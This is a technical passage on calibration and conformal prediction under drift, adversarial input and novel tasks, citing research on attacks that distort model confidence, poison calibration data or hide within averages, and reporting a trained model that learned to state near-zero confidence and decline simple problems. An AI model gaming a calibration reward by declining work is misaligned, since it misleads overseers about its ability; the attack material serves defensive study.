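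Their algorithm, DriftOCP, works in rounds of 3 cases, then 9, then 27, and so on. It sets one threshold for each round from the scores of the previous round. After each outcome, it checks every stretch of the current round that ends with the latest case. If the hits in any stretch differ too much from 90%, it starts again with short rounds. Checking every stretch matters because a run of extra hits can hide a later run of misses.

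With N abrupt changes in T cases, the average distance is of order √((N + 1)/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. For three changes in 10,000 cases, this is 0.02, or two percentage points, ignoring constant factors. The paper proves that no method of this type can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

This requires two assumptions that adaptive conformal inference doesn't need. The cases must be independent of one another, although their distribution may change, and the model that produces the scores must be trained on separate data. Cases aren't independent during an epidemic, because patients infect one another.

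The alarm limit used in the proof is too high to trigger a restart in the round that begins with case 1,093. A restart would take about 6,000 misses in a row, and that round lasts only 2,187 cases. The threshold would still be corrected at the next round. A hospital would want a much lower limit, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Uninformative sets can satisfy even this measure. Suppose the software outputs no diagnosis when the patient's record number ends in 7 and every diagnosis otherwise. Before each patient arrives, the chance of coverage is 90%, so the distance is always zero. DriftOCP wouldn't do this with a sensible score, but because the measure doesn't penalize it, an operator has to check the size of the sets as well as their coverage.

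*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) removes the step size from the basic method, leaving no setting to tune, and gives the best known coverage guarantee over a finite period. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) describes a benefit of shrinking the step size over time instead. If the data turn out to be stable, the chance of coverage for each new case approaches the target, and the long-run guarantee still holds on arbitrary data.

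### Calibrated forecasts of any sequence

Statisticians encountered the same problem with probabilities decades earlier. Suppose a forecaster states a chance of rain each morning by a fixed rule, and an adversary who knows the rule controls the weather. The adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. It then rains on every day with a 30% forecast and on no day with an 80% forecast. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, however long the forecaster continues.

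In 1985, Philip Dawid and David Oakes proved, with a counterexample from Dawid, that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence, as *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) recounts. In 1998, Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may randomize can be calibrated on every sequence. This holds even if an adversary who knows the method and all past forecasts chooses the outcomes, as long as the adversary can't see the current random draw.

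In a simple version, the forecaster states only multiples of 10%. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days with a 40% forecast and on fewer than 50% of the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster picks one of these two values at random, with odds that depend on the two accumulated errors. Rain would tend to improve the record at 50% and worsen the record at 40%, while a dry day would tend to do the reverse. With the right odds, the expected gain and loss almost cancel whether or not it rains, so an adversary choosing the weather gains little from either choice.

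Such a pair of neighbours exists unless one of the values has no accumulated error, in which case the forecaster states that value. Rain can't be too frequent for a forecast of 100% or too rare for one of 0%, so the errors must change sign in between. A finer grid makes the remaining error smaller, but Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that an error of order 1/√T after T days is the best possible in general, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many days.

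Adaptive conformal inference needs no randomness because it guarantees only long-run coverage, which is a single average, whereas calibration has to hold at every stated probability. The method can also ensure that a prediction set contains the true outcome by including every possible outcome. A deterministic rain forecaster can match the average in a similar way by stating 100% whenever the number of rainy days so far exceeds the sum of its past forecasts, and 0% otherwise. The individual forecasts are worthless, but their sum never differs from the number of rainy days by more than one.

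### Calibration without knowledge

The randomizing forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, so a calibrated record doesn't prove expertise. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) therefore recommends testing experts by the Brier score, because it also depends on how informative the forecasts are.

In a system that recalibrates continually, a calibration error near zero shows operators that the feedback loop works. The model may still have lost its ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones, which depends on resolution.

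Feedback can also correct an expert's forecasts without discarding what the expert knows. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the past days with a 70% forecast, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. They prove that, on any sequence, this lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the expert's calibration error. The hospital's Brier score would fall from 0.131 to about 0.124, the value the statistician could otherwise reach only in hindsight.

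The guarantee for "any sequence" is again weaker than it sounds. Suppose it rained on 400 of the first 1,000 days with a 70% forecast, and then the climate changes so that 70% becomes correct. After 100 more such days, it has rained on about 470 of 1,100, so the corrected forecast is 43%, even though the expert's original 70% is now right. The theorem still holds because it compares the result with a single correction for the whole period. A hospital that expects shifts should average over recent patients only, although it then loses the theorem's guarantee.

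Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration, even without knowledge, protects people who act on the forecasts. Suppose a doctor always takes the action that would be best if the stated risk were true. If the risks are calibrated, the doctor couldn't have done better in the long run by switching to another action at any particular stated risk. This holds for any bounded costs and benefits. A doctor who hears "19%" for every patient gets this protection too, but has to treat all of them alike.

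### What feedback requires

All of these methods learn from outcomes, so they need labels quickly. Gibbs and Candès note that theirs is designed for cases where each label is revealed before the next prediction. If the hospital sees 50 patients a day and confirms each diagnosis after 30 days, 1,500 patients get prediction sets before the first correction.

The system also mustn't influence which labels arrive. Suppose doctors test only for the diagnoses in the set and the software records a hit whenever nobody reports a miss. With γ = 0.01, 400 such hits raise the working miss rate from 10% to 50%. The sets shrink, doctors test for even fewer diagnoses, and the recorded coverage stays perfect. Some methods allow for partial feedback, such as the one in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), but they must treat a missing label as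 missing, not as a success.

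## Confidence under adversarial input

Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run coverage even if an adversary picks every outcome. But this coverage is an average over thousands of cases, and an attacker may need an error in only one. Suppose an insurer pays a clinic for each pneumonia case that the hospital's software confirms. The clinic's staff could make small edits to a scan, run the software on every version and submit the one with the result they want.

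An attacker chooses the input after the developer has fixed the model and the threshold, and so can search for cases where they fail, whereas drift occurs independently of the model's mistakes. A calibrated model is wrong on 10% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, and an attacker who submits only cases from that 10% makes it wrong every time. Prediction sets with 90% coverage also fail if the attacker picks from the other 10%, because the new case is then no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Reweighting the calibration data doesn't help, because edited inputs hardly occur in it and the attacker can change the edits at any time.

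An attacker may want confident wrong answers, right answers with useless confidence, or a corrupted calibration set.

### Confident wrong answers

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that an attack can make a model's confidence unreliable without changing any of its answers. The attack made tiny changes to ImageNet photographs that raised the model's confidence in wrong answers and lowered it in right ones.

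In one experiment, attackers with full knowledge of a network, EfficientNet-B0, changed each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range. Almost all of the network's most confident 20% of answers were then wrong. Its accuracy stayed at 77.7%, so the attack had moved nearly all of the network's errors to the answers that a careful user would trust most.

Attackers without access to the network can design the input changes using other networks. Galil and El-Yaniv measured how such attacks affect the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible confidence cut-offs. The attack raised this rate from 6.9% to 18.5% for EfficientNet-B0, and from 7.0% to 43.7% for a network of the same design as the attacker's own. For an ensemble of five networks, the rate rose from 6.4% to between 18% and 28%, depending on how closely the attacker's networks matched. Averaging several networks helps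 against this attack, as it does against blur, but the error rate still rises substantially.

The attack requires the correct labels, which can be hard to get on a large scale, though Galil and El-Yaniv note that another accurate model could supply them. Some attackers don't need labels. For example, someone who wants a lender to go bankrupt could raise the confidence of every loan approval.

### Right answers with useless confidence

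If a company sends every answer with confidence below 0.8 to human reviewers, an attacker who lowers the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 can overload the reviewers with correct answers.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence that language models state in words. They asked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 200 questions from each of three benchmarks, then edited the questions while trying to preserve their meaning. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the stated confidence on 29% of questions, with an average drop of 18.5 percentage points on those questions. A rougher mix of synonyms, swapped words and deletions lowered it on 42.5%, with an average drop of 17.6 points.

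The rougher edits also changed 42% of the originally correct answers. But some of this is ordinary instability. Adding random words to Llama-3-8B's instructions lowered its average confidence by only 0.3 points but changed 45% of its correct answers, compared with 56% for words chosen to lower its confidence.

Obadinma and Zhu also used sentences from an existing benchmark that were designed to cause wrong answers. Accuracy fell, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. They count this as robustness, but it is a calibration failure, because confidence should have fallen along with accuracy.

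Confidence fell less in GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, by 11 to 14 points when it fell at all. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not apply to current systems. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made things worse.

### Corrupted calibration data

An attacker who can alter the calibration set can reduce coverage without changing the new inputs. In the hospital example, the threshold is the 90th smallest score among 99 calibration patients. If the attacker replaces k of the highest scores with very low ones, the threshold becomes the original (90 − k)th smallest score, so five false records reduce coverage from 90% to 85%. In general, k false records among n can reduce the guarantee by at most k/(n + 1), so five among 999 would reduce it by at most half a percentage point.

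The attacker can also make the sets useless by adding very high scores. If ten of the 99 records have such scores, the threshold rises so far that every set contains every diagnosis.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) defines protection against both attacks. A prediction set is "coverage reliable" if the attacker can't remove a label from it, and "size reliable" if the attacker can't add one. The definitions also cover false records in the training data, which can change the model itself. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes one defence, which is to train several models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions.

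Methods that learn from outcomes have a similar weakness. If someone hides half of all misses from adaptive conformal inference, the method still brings the recorded miss rate to 10%, but the true rate is 20%. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) proposes filtering out false reports or compensating for them. Some false reports are easy to recognize. For example, a reported miss must be false if the prediction set contained every diagnosis.

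### Raising the threshold

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to protect prediction sets against inputs altered by an attacker. Without this protection, an attack on CIFAR-10 reduced the coverage of conformal sets from 90% to about 30%.

Suppose an edit of limited size can raise the nonconformity score of any label by at most δ. Then

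score of edited input ≤ score of original input + δ.

The original is an ordinary case, so its correct label scores at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%. When it does, the label's score after the edit is at most the threshold plus δ. Raising the threshold by δ therefore preserves 90% coverage against every attack within the size limit, including attacks not yet invented. If the hospital's threshold is 0.80 and δ is 0.05, the software would list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15 instead of 0.20.

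The hard part is finding δ, because a tiny edit can completely change a neural network's output. Gendler and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting scores. An edit of size r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If the noise has a much larger standard deviation σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the two averages must be close. For scores between 0 and 1, an average of s can rise to at most

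Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, an average score of 0.70 can rise to at most 0.85. Gendler and colleagues use Φ⁻¹(s) as the score, so δ is simply r/σ for any network.

The size r of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of size r = 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by less than 0.5% of its range.

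A computer can only estimate the average from a limited number of noisy copies of the input, and the original method did not allow for the error in that estimate. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that later work found the method's formal guarantee invalid, and that the corrected version often produced prediction sets containing every label.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, avoid the estimate by adding noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then applying the smoothing bound to the probability of coverage itself. An edit of size r can lower coverage from 1 − α to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ). The developer therefore calibrates to a higher target; for r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a target of 96.3% guarantees 90% coverage under attack.

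The table shows the downside of this approach when nobody attacks. In every row, σ = 0.5 and 90% coverage is guaranteed against edits up to the given size.

| Largest edit, r | CIFAR-10, labels per set (of 10) | CIFAR-10, coverage without attack | ImageNet, labels per set (of 1,000) | ImageNet, coverage without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.7 | 92% | 14 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 97% | 34 | 96% |
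| 0.50 | 5.3 | 99% | 98 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 100% | 275 | 99.8% |

At r = 1, the ImageNet sets contained all 1,000 labels. At r = 0.75, the CIFAR-10 sets contained every label because the calibration set was too small. The target there rises to 99.7%, which requires about 370 calibration images, and the researchers used about 205. More calibration data should give smaller sets.

The method is also fast because it needs only one noisy copy of each image. With a large model, it processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes. The method in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), which needs 128 copies per image, would take almost six hours to produce prediction sets of similar size. But the single-copy guarantee holds only on average over the noise, so the software must draw new noise for every input. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break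 the coverage guarantee.

Proving that an edit can't change a model's answer to a particular input usually takes about 2,000 runs of the model. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski replace the proof with a one-run check, calibrated so that on average at most 5% of inputs pass with an answer that an edit has changed. On ImageNet, with edits up to 0.14, 56% of images passed the check, compared with 70% for the full proof. The guarantee doesn't hold for any particular input or group, so an attacker who learns which inputs pass with changed answers can concentrate on them.

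### Certified calibration

Suppose a model gives ten answers with confidence 0.8 and eight are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. An attacker who can move each confidence anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9 does the most harm by lowering the right answers to 0.7 and raising the wrong ones to 0.9. If these values fall in different bins, ECE rises from 0 to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, while accuracy stays at 80%.

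In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised a real network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any of its answers. They did this by changing the pixels of ImageNet images by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. Attacks that lowered or raised every confidence, without using the correct labels, still increased ECE to about 25%. The worst of these attacks had less effect on a network trained on attacked images, raising its ECE from 9.0% to 13.5%.

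Smoothing can guarantee that an answer stays the same and that its confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, which limits how bad calibration can get. The Brier score is worst when every right answer has confidence l and every wrong one has confidence u. In the example with ten answers, where l is 0.7 and u is 0.9, the score rises from 0.16 to an exact upper bound of 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.234.

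ECE has no such simple formula, because moving an answer to another bin changes which errors cancel. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst combination, so their ECE figure is an estimate and the true worst case could be higher. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which no edit of the given size can change its answer. "Calibration training" means further training on images edited to damage calibration, and its column shows the better of two versions.

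| Largest edit, r | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found, standard adversarial training | Worst ECE found, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

Calibration training helps mainly against larger edits, and on ImageNet it hardly helped. Even at 0.20, a worst-case ECE of 27% is too large for anyone to rely on a stated confidence of 0.9. The figures also exclude images for which smoothing could not guarantee the answer.

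### Changes that are not small

Many attacks in the physical world exceed these size limits. Turning the object or changing the light can alter almost every pixel. Even a sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph, or 0.2% of the picture, can be too large. If it changes each of the 300 colour values by half the range, the size of the edit is 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7, and the ImageNet sets above were already useless at a size of 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that, without further knowledge of the network, Gaussian smoothing protects against exactly those edits within a certain radius, so it gives no guarantee against the sticker.

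Changes to text have no obvious measure of size. A developer can limit how many words an attacker inserts or deletes, but a paraphrase may replace most of the words and keep the meaning, while deleting "not" reverses it. The similarity measure that Obadinma and Zhu used is closer to measuring changes in meaning, but the Gaussian bound above doesn't apply to it.

Another approach is to ignore whatever the attacker can change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) does this for software that detects break-ins from network traffic. It looks for features that the attacker's changes don't affect and computes the score from those alone. δ is then zero however large the changes are. The software loses the information in the other features, and the guarantee fails if the attacker finds a way to change one of the remaining ones.

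Robust conformal prediction also assumes that the attacker starts from an ordinary input. If the clinic's staff invent a scan, or search their files for the patient on whom the software does worst, the starting scan is no longer exchangeable with the calibration patients' scans, and raising the threshold by δ no longer guarantees coverage.

### Attacks hidden in the average

Suppose attackers control 2% of the hospital's traffic and the prediction sets never contain the right diagnosis for those cases. Overall coverage is then

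0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 0% = 88.2%.

This drop of 1.8 percentage points is smaller than the typical 3-point variation from randomly choosing 99 calibration patients. A later section explains how many labels it takes to detect a small drop.

The attack is also hard to detect from expected calibration error (ECE). If the system is otherwise calibrated and gives wrong answers with confidence 0.99 on the 2% of inputs that were attacked, its ECE is only about 2%. The ImageNet network of Emde and colleagues had a higher ECE than that before any attack.

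Adaptive conformal inference can make the attack harder to see, because it enlarges the sets until the operator sees overall coverage back at the 90% target. If the sets for attacked cases still never contain the correct answer, coverage for everyone else has to rise to 91.8%. Ordinary patients then get longer lists, and the attacked cases get no protection.

Checking coverage separately for each source can expose the attack. If all the attacked cases come from a clinic that supplies 4% of the traffic, that clinic's coverage is only 45%. Attackers can avoid detection by spreading their cases over many sources.

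Some attackers may want the operator to notice an attack on a model's calibration because, as Emde and colleagues point out, the operator may take the model out of service when its measured calibration deteriorates.

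## Confidence on tasks unlike the training data

Calibration is a property of a group of cases, so when someone gives a language model a new kind of task, it is unclear which group of past cases applies.

### One task, two classes

Suppose the hospital gives GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, a page of staffing rules and asks which nurse can work on Tuesday night. The model names a nurse and gives a confidence of 70%. Finding the answer means fitting several people into a timetable, as in the scheduling puzzles of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, though the question looks like reading comprehension because the answer follows from a short text. When Michael and colleagues tested GPT-4o on both kinds of question, it answered 93% of the reading questions correctly but only 36% of the puzzles.

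"70% sure" could refer to every answer, on any subject, to which the model attaches 70%. That may be accurate overall and still be of little use for staff rotas. It could also refer to repeated attempts at this one question, so that 70 of 100 fresh replies would name a suitable nurse. Or it could be a bet on the class. If the rota has a 60% chance of behaving like the reading questions and a 40% chance of behaving like the puzzles, the chance of a correct answer is

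0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.70.

The 70% estimate is sensible, and it would be calibrated across many new kinds of task if 60% of them turned out to resemble reading. But the hospital has only one new kind of task. If it asks 200 rota questions, it should expect either about 186 correct answers or about 72, not the 140 that 70% suggests.

Deciding whether reading questions or puzzles are the better guide to a model's accuracy on rotas is an example of what philosophers call the reference-class problem. More data on reading and puzzles won't solve it, because the doubt is about which data apply. Checking a few dozen rota answers would help, but then the task would no longer be new. How much the choice matters depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99% of the reading questions and 97% of the puzzles correctly, so either comparison gives nearly the same estimate.

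GPT-4o's own confidence gave no warning of the difference. It averaged 79% on the reading questions and 86% on the puzzles.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "C" can serve as the model's confidence in answer C. This works badly for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because once the reasoning names C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Token probabilities also depend on inference settings such as temperature (see the section on exchangeability).

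A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any commercial model, but the numbers are coarse. In one test by Michael and colleagues, models without extended reasoning gave a multiple of 5% for 91% of their answers. Rewording a question can also lower the stated confidence, and some of the attacks in the previous section exploited this.

An operator can also ask the same question many times and use the share of replies that agree as a measure of confidence, but this takes more compute because the model must generate every reply. The fourth method is to train a probe, a small model that uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be correct. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which later work builds on.

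Zollo, Wang and Zemel compared all four in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026). They tested 36 combinations of nine reasoning models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and five collections of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
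|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole reply | 0.197 | 0.66 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.62 |
| Stated number | 0.268 | 0.64 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.84 |
| Probe, trained and recalibrated with correct answers | 0.051 | 0.73 |

Agreement was best at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the probe had the lowest calibration error. But the probe was trained on labelled questions from the same collection as the test questions, and a new task comes without labels.

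### Hard questions and easy questions

Michael and colleagues, who published their analysis plan before collecting the data, found that the models were overconfident by nine percentage points on average. This average combines overconfidence on hard tests with underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s.

The LifeEval test is designed to vary difficulty without changing the subject. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability for every guess, so researchers can check each stated confidence directly, without grouping answers into bins.

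When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only 46. The researchers explain the hard-easy effect by saying that confidence is a noisy signal that responds too weakly to difficulty.

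Recalibrating a model on one task is risky when the next task may be harder. GPT-4o was underconfident on the reading questions, so a developer who recalibrated on them would raise its confidence. The same adjustment would worsen its overconfidence on the puzzles, where its stated confidence was 86% and its accuracy was 36%.

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, were much better calibrated on LifeEval than ordinary chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, against 0.150 for chat models, and the correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94, against 0.48. Part of this advantage may come from memorization. An automated check found strong evidence of memorized life-table values in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from GPT-o3. It found almost no such evidence for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude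 Sonnet 4, but their ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06 were still lower than the best chat model's 0.085.

Good calibration on LifeEval didn't carry over to other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.33 on the LSAT puzzles and 0.45 on a test in which the prompt presented a ready-made answer as the model's own. About half of those answers were deliberately false, but the model's average stated confidence was 96%.

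### Newer models, and a measure of guessing

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on 200 new four-option questions, kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books and facts that no model could know. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

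Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of the newest models and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it can hide differences in calibration. The volunteer had the best ECE, 0.053, followed by GPT-5 at its standard setting with 0.067. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 83%, but an ECE of 0.086.

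On the unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, the better models usually stated 25% confidence. This is encouraging, but the researchers had explained in the prompt that 25 means guessing randomly among four options. A user with a new task can't supply that kind of reference class. The models were also right more than a quarter of the time, so the wrong options were probably easier to rule out than the researchers intended.

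The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" for its AA-Omniscience test, which lets a model decline to answer factual questions. The rate is the share of questions on which the model guessed instead of declining, among those it did not answer correctly. This figure is easy to mistake for a measure of calibration.

A model that answers every question has a rate of 100%, because the rate is the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly rather than declined. This is true even if the model is perfectly calibrated and states 30% confidence in each doubtful answer. Another model might answer 50 of 100 questions, get 40 right and decline the rest. Its rate is only 10/60, or 17%. But if it states 99% confidence in every answer, it is overconfident by 19 points, because only 80% of its answers are right.

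Whether a model declines a question depends on its confidence and on the threshold of confidence it needs to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with an option to decline. Token probabilities from the first round predicted which questions a model would decline. Stated confidence improved the prediction, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 27B declined less often when the researchers strengthened its internal confidence signal. A high guessing rate can therefore come from inflated confidence or from a low threshold, and AA-Omniscience doesn't distinguish between them.

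### What trained confidence measures

A developer can train a language model to predict its own success, but the predictions can fail on new subjects. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) shows why by investigating what such training teaches.

The researchers tested ten small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Each model had to estimate its chance of success before answering. They added a probe at the end of each network and trained it, together with a small set of extra weights, to match the model's true accuracy on each question. They held out whole topics for testing. In medicine, for example, they trained on questions about surgery and pharmacology and tested on questions about eyes, skin and physiology.

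The models answered directly, without written reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of each option. "Accuracy" on a question is the probability of the correct option. "Consistency" measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. The table gives four examples in which A is the correct answer.

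| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A model in the second row gives the same wrong answer almost every time. Its consistency is as high as in the first row.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy on the test topics, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. (The first figure comes from written numbers and the second from the probe, so training may not account for the whole difference.)

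The medical results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, show that the probe had learned to predict the model's consistency more than its accuracy. The probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was high on many questions where the model's accuracy was close to zero because the model reliably chose the same wrong option. The probe never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

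Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, but the training questions included multiplication by longer numbers and the other one-digit operations, so the test differed little from the training data.

Yax and colleagues then tested every trained model on every collection. After training on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on the academic and medical questions. After training on academic or medical questions, it tracked consistency on all the test sets. The researchers measured how different in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was from the nearest training questions. The greater the difference, the more closely confidence tracked consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so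 this difference explains about a quarter of the variation.

The timing during training fits this account. On the academic and medical questions, confidence first came to track consistency on both training and test topics. Later it also matched accuracy almost perfectly, but only on the training questions. The probe seems to have learned which kinds of training question the model gets wrong, and that knowledge doesn't extend to topics it wasn't trained on.

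Confidence might track consistency only because the probe reads the network's final layer, just before the network computes the answer probabilities. To test this, the researchers repeated the study with the probe in the middle of the network. Confidence still tracked consistency, and its closer link to accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

Suppose a language model has learned a dosing rule from old textbooks and gives the same outdated dose every time. If the developer trained its confidence on graded questions about that drug, its confidence in the dose can be low. But if that training didn't cover the drug's specialty, the model's confidence depends on how consistent its answers are, so it stays high. Sampling more answers won't reveal the error, because they will all give the same dose.

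For example, if 95% of the model's consistent answers are correct in the subjects the developer tested but 70% are correct in the new specialty, a confidence of 0.95 is 25 points too high in that specialty. Consistent errors get the same confidence as correct answers, just as the elderly patients in the pneumonia example shared a confidence value with patients unlike them. But here the developer can't identify the group in advance, because nobody knows which of the model's consistent answers are false.

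Confidence that tracks consistency is still useful, since a model whose answers vary is usually less likely to be right. Tracking consistency was also the part of the training that transferred. But the study covers only small models that recall facts without written reasoning. Larger models may make fewer consistent errors, and written reasoning may expose some of them. Yax and colleagues did not test either possibility.

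### Methods that transfer better

Models trained with some methods keep much of their calibration on new subjects. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The first has to match the share of repeated attempts at the question that succeed, and the second has to match whether this particular answer is correct. Earlier methods used a single number for both meanings of "70% sure".

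The training data were 30,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the final confidence of a model with 30 billion parameters on held-out mathematics and on three other subjects.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE before training | ECE after training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.80 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.86 |
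| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.67 |

Calibration on science questions was almost as good as on mathematics. The model was almost always wrong on SimpleQA, but its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.399 implies an average confidence of about 45%. Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets to test their explanation. This raised ECE on all three new subjects, for example from 0.111 to 0.256 on TriviaQA.

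One model compared with CALIBER shows that a low ECE on the training subject can be misleading. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, about the same as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.51, which is close to chance. Stating 80.5% confidence for every answer would have given the same ECE, because 82.8% of its answers were correct. On the other three tests its accuracy was 61%, 62% and 5%, so a constant 80.5% would give ECEs of about 0.19, 0.18 and 0.76. The measured ECEs match these almost exactly, because the model had learned the base rate of one collection of mathematics problems.

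That comparison model was a simplified version of CoCA, a method from *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The full version rewards the tokens that state the confidence separately from the answer. The model states its confidence first, in about ten tokens, so a system can send low-confidence questions to a stronger model before generating an answer. Li and colleagues also trained on mathematics alone. The table shows ECE for the original and trained models.

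| Model size | Mathematics | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.77 → 0.09 | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.72 → 0.09 |
| 3 billion | 0.54 → 0.09 | 0.30 → 0.28 | 0.66 → 0.14 |
| 7 billion | 0.52 → 0.10 | 0.22 → 0.16 | 0.58 → 0.26 |

Every model improved greatly on mathematics, but the 3-billion-parameter model hardly improved on programming. A separate probe transferred even less predictably. For the 7-billion-parameter model, its ECE was 0.12 on mathematics, 0.21 on factual questions and 0.71 on programming. Since 77% of the programs were correct, the probe must have rated most of them as likely failures.

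Li and colleagues also tried training the model for accuracy first and then for confidence. The model learned to state a confidence of 0.3% or 0.5% and then decline to solve simple problems. These confidences were almost perfectly calibrated, since a model that doesn't answer is never correct.

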